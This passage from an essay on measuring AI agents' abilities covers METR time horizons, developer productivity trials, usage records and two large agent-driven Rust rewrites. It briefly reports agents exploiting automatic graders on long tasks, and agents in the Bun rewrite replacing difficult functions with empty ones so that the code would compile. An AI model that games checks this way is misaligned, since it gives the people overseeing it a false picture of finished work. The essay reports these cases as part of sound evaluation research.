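Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR replies that horizons in other domains have also grown exponentially, from different starting points.

Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, doesn't accept this. In an exchange with Transformer readers, Witkin argues that the other benchmarks have the same defects. Many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models for all of them. Witkin concludes that the graph shows AI is improving at software engineering, which everyone already knew, and should not change anyone's view of how fast it is improving.

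That criticism goes too far for METR's own tasks, where horizons span several orders of magnitude and the doubling time changes little despite large errors in the human times. It is much stronger when people apply the trend to work in general. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which human time poorly predicted whether a model would succeed, METR's own on video understanding and another on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where long tasks aren't reliably harder than short ones, the calculation still produces a horizon, but that horizon means very little.

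Automatic grading creates a further bias. Kwa acknowledges that METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the automatically graded ones companies use in training to fully avoid overstating real performance, which is hard. Agents also exploit graders. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the recorded successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR checks for such runs and rescores them before it publishes a horizon. It can't do the same for work that passes without exploiting the grader but that nobody would use, such as the roughly half of passing code changes that maintainers would reject.

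Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the total gap from figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At 80% success, the horizons for real tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam derived these longer horizons from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and METR didn't measure them. The companies' staff may also give models a different mix of work from METR's. These differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of 30.

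Some criticisms suggest that horizons are too short. Like many benchmark designers, METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't yet do. Some critics also thought METR understated what agents can do by testing them in its own harness instead of Claude Code or Codex, which many programmers use. METR tried both and found no significant difference from its own harness.

### What a horizon says about a job

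An agent with an eight-hour horizon may work for less than eight hours, because METR's agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Adding up small jobs doesn't lengthen a horizon. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because each step of a long task depends on what came before, as in tracking down a fault in a complicated system.

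The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that differ greatly. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An eight-hour horizon means, at most, that the agent would probably complete about half of a set of self-contained programming tasks with checkable results, each of which would take a capable newcomer a day. Most jobs also require talking to other people, knowing the history of a project and meeting standards that no program can check. None of the tasks in METR's suite at the time of Kwa's note involved going back and forth with a person, so Kwa can't say whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none.

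Doubling the horizon doesn't double the work an agent takes over. Some tasks aren't worth automating unless the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. A better agent may need help half as often, but its remaining mistakes are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. Kwa says that to convert a horizon into hours saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent, checking its output and doing parts of the work themselves.

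## Trials with workers and records of deployed agents

In early 2025, METR ran a trial comparing how long 16 programmers took on real tasks with and without AI tools. The tools slowed them down, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In later records, people mostly used agents for short, supervised runs. But in 2026 two engineers reported that agents they directed had rewritten programs of more than half a million lines.

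### The 2025 trial

The developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each listed bug reports, new features and other work the project needed, and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

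The developers had to describe each task before the coin flip because AI can change the amount of output without changing how much work gets done. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes and found gains of 14% to 51%. In METR's trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, so a study that counted lines would have found a large gain.

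Becker and colleagues measured the effect as the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one. On the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI. But the coin flips happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%. Nobody had expected a slowdown:

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
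| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The researchers examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large, complex code. The tools were unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. The trial was too small to measure how much each cause contributed.

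An agent that can often do a task may still slow its user down. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and an agent succeeds at it half the time. If instructing the agent, waiting and checking take 35 minutes, and the developer starts again by hand after a failure, the task takes an average of 35 + 0.5 × 60, or 65 minutes. If that overhead were 15 minutes, the average would be 45 minutes with the same success rate. A trial like METR's measures how much AI helps a person, which also depends on the overhead and on how fast the person is alone. METR suspects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have a one-hour time horizon and still slow developers down partly because some work passes tests but isn't ready to use.

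The result applies to experts on mature projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, and Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. They cite two earlier trials in which AI made programmers 56% and 21% faster on set exercises, one of them writing a very basic web server. They also cite research that found substantial gains outside software. The slowdown is good evidence against assuming that an AI with a high benchmark score will save an expert time, but it doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general.

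### The second trial

METR (2026) published results from a second trial in February. The trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

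Both intervals in the second trial are consistent with no change, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the estimates. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Other developers refused to take part, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably led more to refuse. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

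A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 5% of the time on 60% of them and 50% on the rest. The average saving is 23%, but the trial will find 5% if the developer submits only the first kind. In an outside analysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit. The larger speedup on those tasks fits METR's explanation, although the data can't show how much time AI would have saved on tasks that nobody submitted.

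Task times are also hard to measure when developers run several agents at once. Suppose three tasks would each take 40 minutes by hand, and a developer with three agents finishes them all in an hour. If she records the whole hour for each task, each seems to take 50% longer with AI. She actually averages 20 minutes per task, half the time it would take by hand. Some participants told METR that they worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to report the time for each task.

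METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest a material speedup but calls this type of trial unreliable. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but the people who rely most on AI would be even less willing to join.

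Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people judging their own speed. In May, METR (2026) reported survey results with median estimates of a 3x increase in speed and a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of work. The developers in the first trial thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, their real speedup would be about 2x, but this is only a rough guide because the people and tools were different. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

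### How people use agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions with its models, some in its coding agent, Claude Code, and some in software that customers built. In Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn, which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

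People supervised much of this work. New users let Claude Code act without their approval of each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions).

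Anthropic's researchers looked at nearly a million tool calls in the customers' software. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). Claude made these classifications without information about whether someone reviewed the work later. An agent that makes 100 calls also counts 100 times as much in the sample as an agent that makes one, so the 73% isn't the share of tasks or companies with supervision.

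Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' habits were also changing. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, but acknowledges that this can't be compared directly with the length of a turn. The conclusion is plausible but hard to establish from usage records, which contain only the tasks people chose to delegate. Users may keep runs short because the tasks are small, because they are overcautious, or because they have learned where the agent goes wrong.

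Heavy use doesn't prove success either. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, presumably because they find it worthwhile. But many developers in METR's first trial also kept using Cursor, and some said that the work took less effort with AI, even though it took longer on average.

### Agents in production

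Companies restrict their agents even more deliberately. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in regular or pilot use. Among the systems whose builders reported step counts, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of subtasks in advance. One such agent helps clinicians get insurance approval by checking coverage, then medical necessity, then risks.

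Frequent checks make an unreliable agent more useful, because errors have less chance to build up. An agent that has an independent 95% chance of getting each step right, and never corrects a mistake, completes 77% of five-step runs. The limits therefore don't show how many steps an agent could manage alone, and an agent with a mediocre score on long tasks may still be useful at work. Interviewed teams reported that agents taking minutes to respond were still ten times faster than people.

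This evidence favours deployments that worked. The researchers looked for systems already in use, and many participants came from their own professional networks. Some percentages also rest on few answers. The finding that 74% of systems rely on human evaluation, for example, comes from 31 respondents. The interviews and survey date from 2025, before the newest models.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark, relying on user feedback, monitoring, and comparisons between versions in live use. That makes it hard to tell whether an agent that ranks higher on a benchmark also succeeds more often in deployment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses what to do when a public ranking conflicts with experience in deployment, but acknowledges that its evidence is one practitioner's benchmark and one anecdote.

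Some benchmarks come closer to real use by taking their tasks from it. *REAP* (2026) turns developers' real sessions with a coding assistant into test tasks, keeping the informal wording of the original requests. Five leading models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. *AlphaEval* (2026) has 94 tasks based on companies' requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in Claude Code but 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex, so a company that considers only the model when choosing an agent could end up with one that scores about 11 points lower.

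Both benchmarks measure success on copies of real tasks, which is still different from success in use. Researchers could measure success in use more directly by running several agents on the same live requests without showing users the results, then asking the people who made the requests to judge a sample. They could compare the resulting ranking of the agents with their ranking on public benchmarks.

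### Two very large rewrites

Some case reports from 2026 describe work far larger than anything in these records. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. GitHub, which hosts software projects, moved the program that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises the cost and the time it took.

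| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig to translate | More than 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Duration | 11 days | About three and a half months |
| Cost of running the models | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Human work | One engineer monitoring the agents | About three weeks of one engineer's time, plus colleagues' work |
| Engineer's estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one to two years |

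Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, mostly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. At least two other agents checked each coding agent's work for faults.

Sumner also had to fix the process several times. Early on, the agents ran commands that interfered with one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when told to make the code compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Checking only for compiler errors would not have caught this, and similar shortcuts produce unearned passes on benchmarks. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds.

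Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. Sumner merged the Rust version once it passed the whole suite on six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One occurred because an instruction was inside a check that Rust removes from finished releases, so it ran in the developers' version but not in the released one.

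Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result, but others can check some of it. The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which is good evidence that the new version is in everyday use.

The Copilot rewrite was more gradual, with GitHub's engineers replacing one component at a time while they kept releasing the product. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 sets of changes, with automated tests and human review. GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues of the engineer, Stephen Toub, reviewed the work and built the connections to other languages. No one read all the new code.

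The savings are estimates because nobody did either rewrite by hand, but they aren't obviously inflated. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months could take two years because the old program kept changing in the meantime. But Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the Bun rewrite, so the agents made a new project possible rather than saving three salaries.

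### Whether a short test could have predicted them

The usual reading of a score on short tasks would have suggested that the Bun rewrite was impossible. If an agent has an independent 99% chance of translating each file correctly, its chance of getting all 1,448 right is about one in two million. A task that takes three engineers a year is also far beyond any time horizon that METR has measured.

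The agents' first full translation didn't work at all, and sorting out the dependencies between its parts revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. The agents used these errors to locate faults, and the test suite then exposed others that the compiler couldn't detect. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. With checks this good, an agent's success on a single attempt matters less than how often it can repair the faults that the checks find.

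Most short-task benchmarks don't measure that kind of repair, or how well a person can direct dozens of agents. They also have much smaller budgets. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had at most $150 per project, and the Bun rewrite cost 1,100 times as much. A test could have come closer to the conditions of the rewrite by giving agents a smaller program to translate, a strong test suite, and enough time and money to keep correcting their work. It still wouldn't have shown whether the method would work on a program many times larger.

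Much other work lacks the conditions that made these rewrites possible. Engineer's Codex points out that the old program serves as a specification for the new one, whereas developers of a new product must decide what it should do and how it should feel to use. Even in a rewrite, agents can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. A company that wants a marketing plan or a reorganised finance department has no test suite with a million checks. The rewrites are good evidence that short tests can greatly understate what supervised agents do on work with strong automatic checks, but weak evidence about work without them.

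One well-documented success shows that something can be done, but not how often attempts succeed. Sumner didn't expect the rewrite to work when he started. If he had given up after a week, he might never have written about it, and other teams may have abandoned similar projects without publishing anything. Companies could make such reports more informative by listing their large agent projects when they begin, each with a budget and a test of success, and later publishing every outcome.
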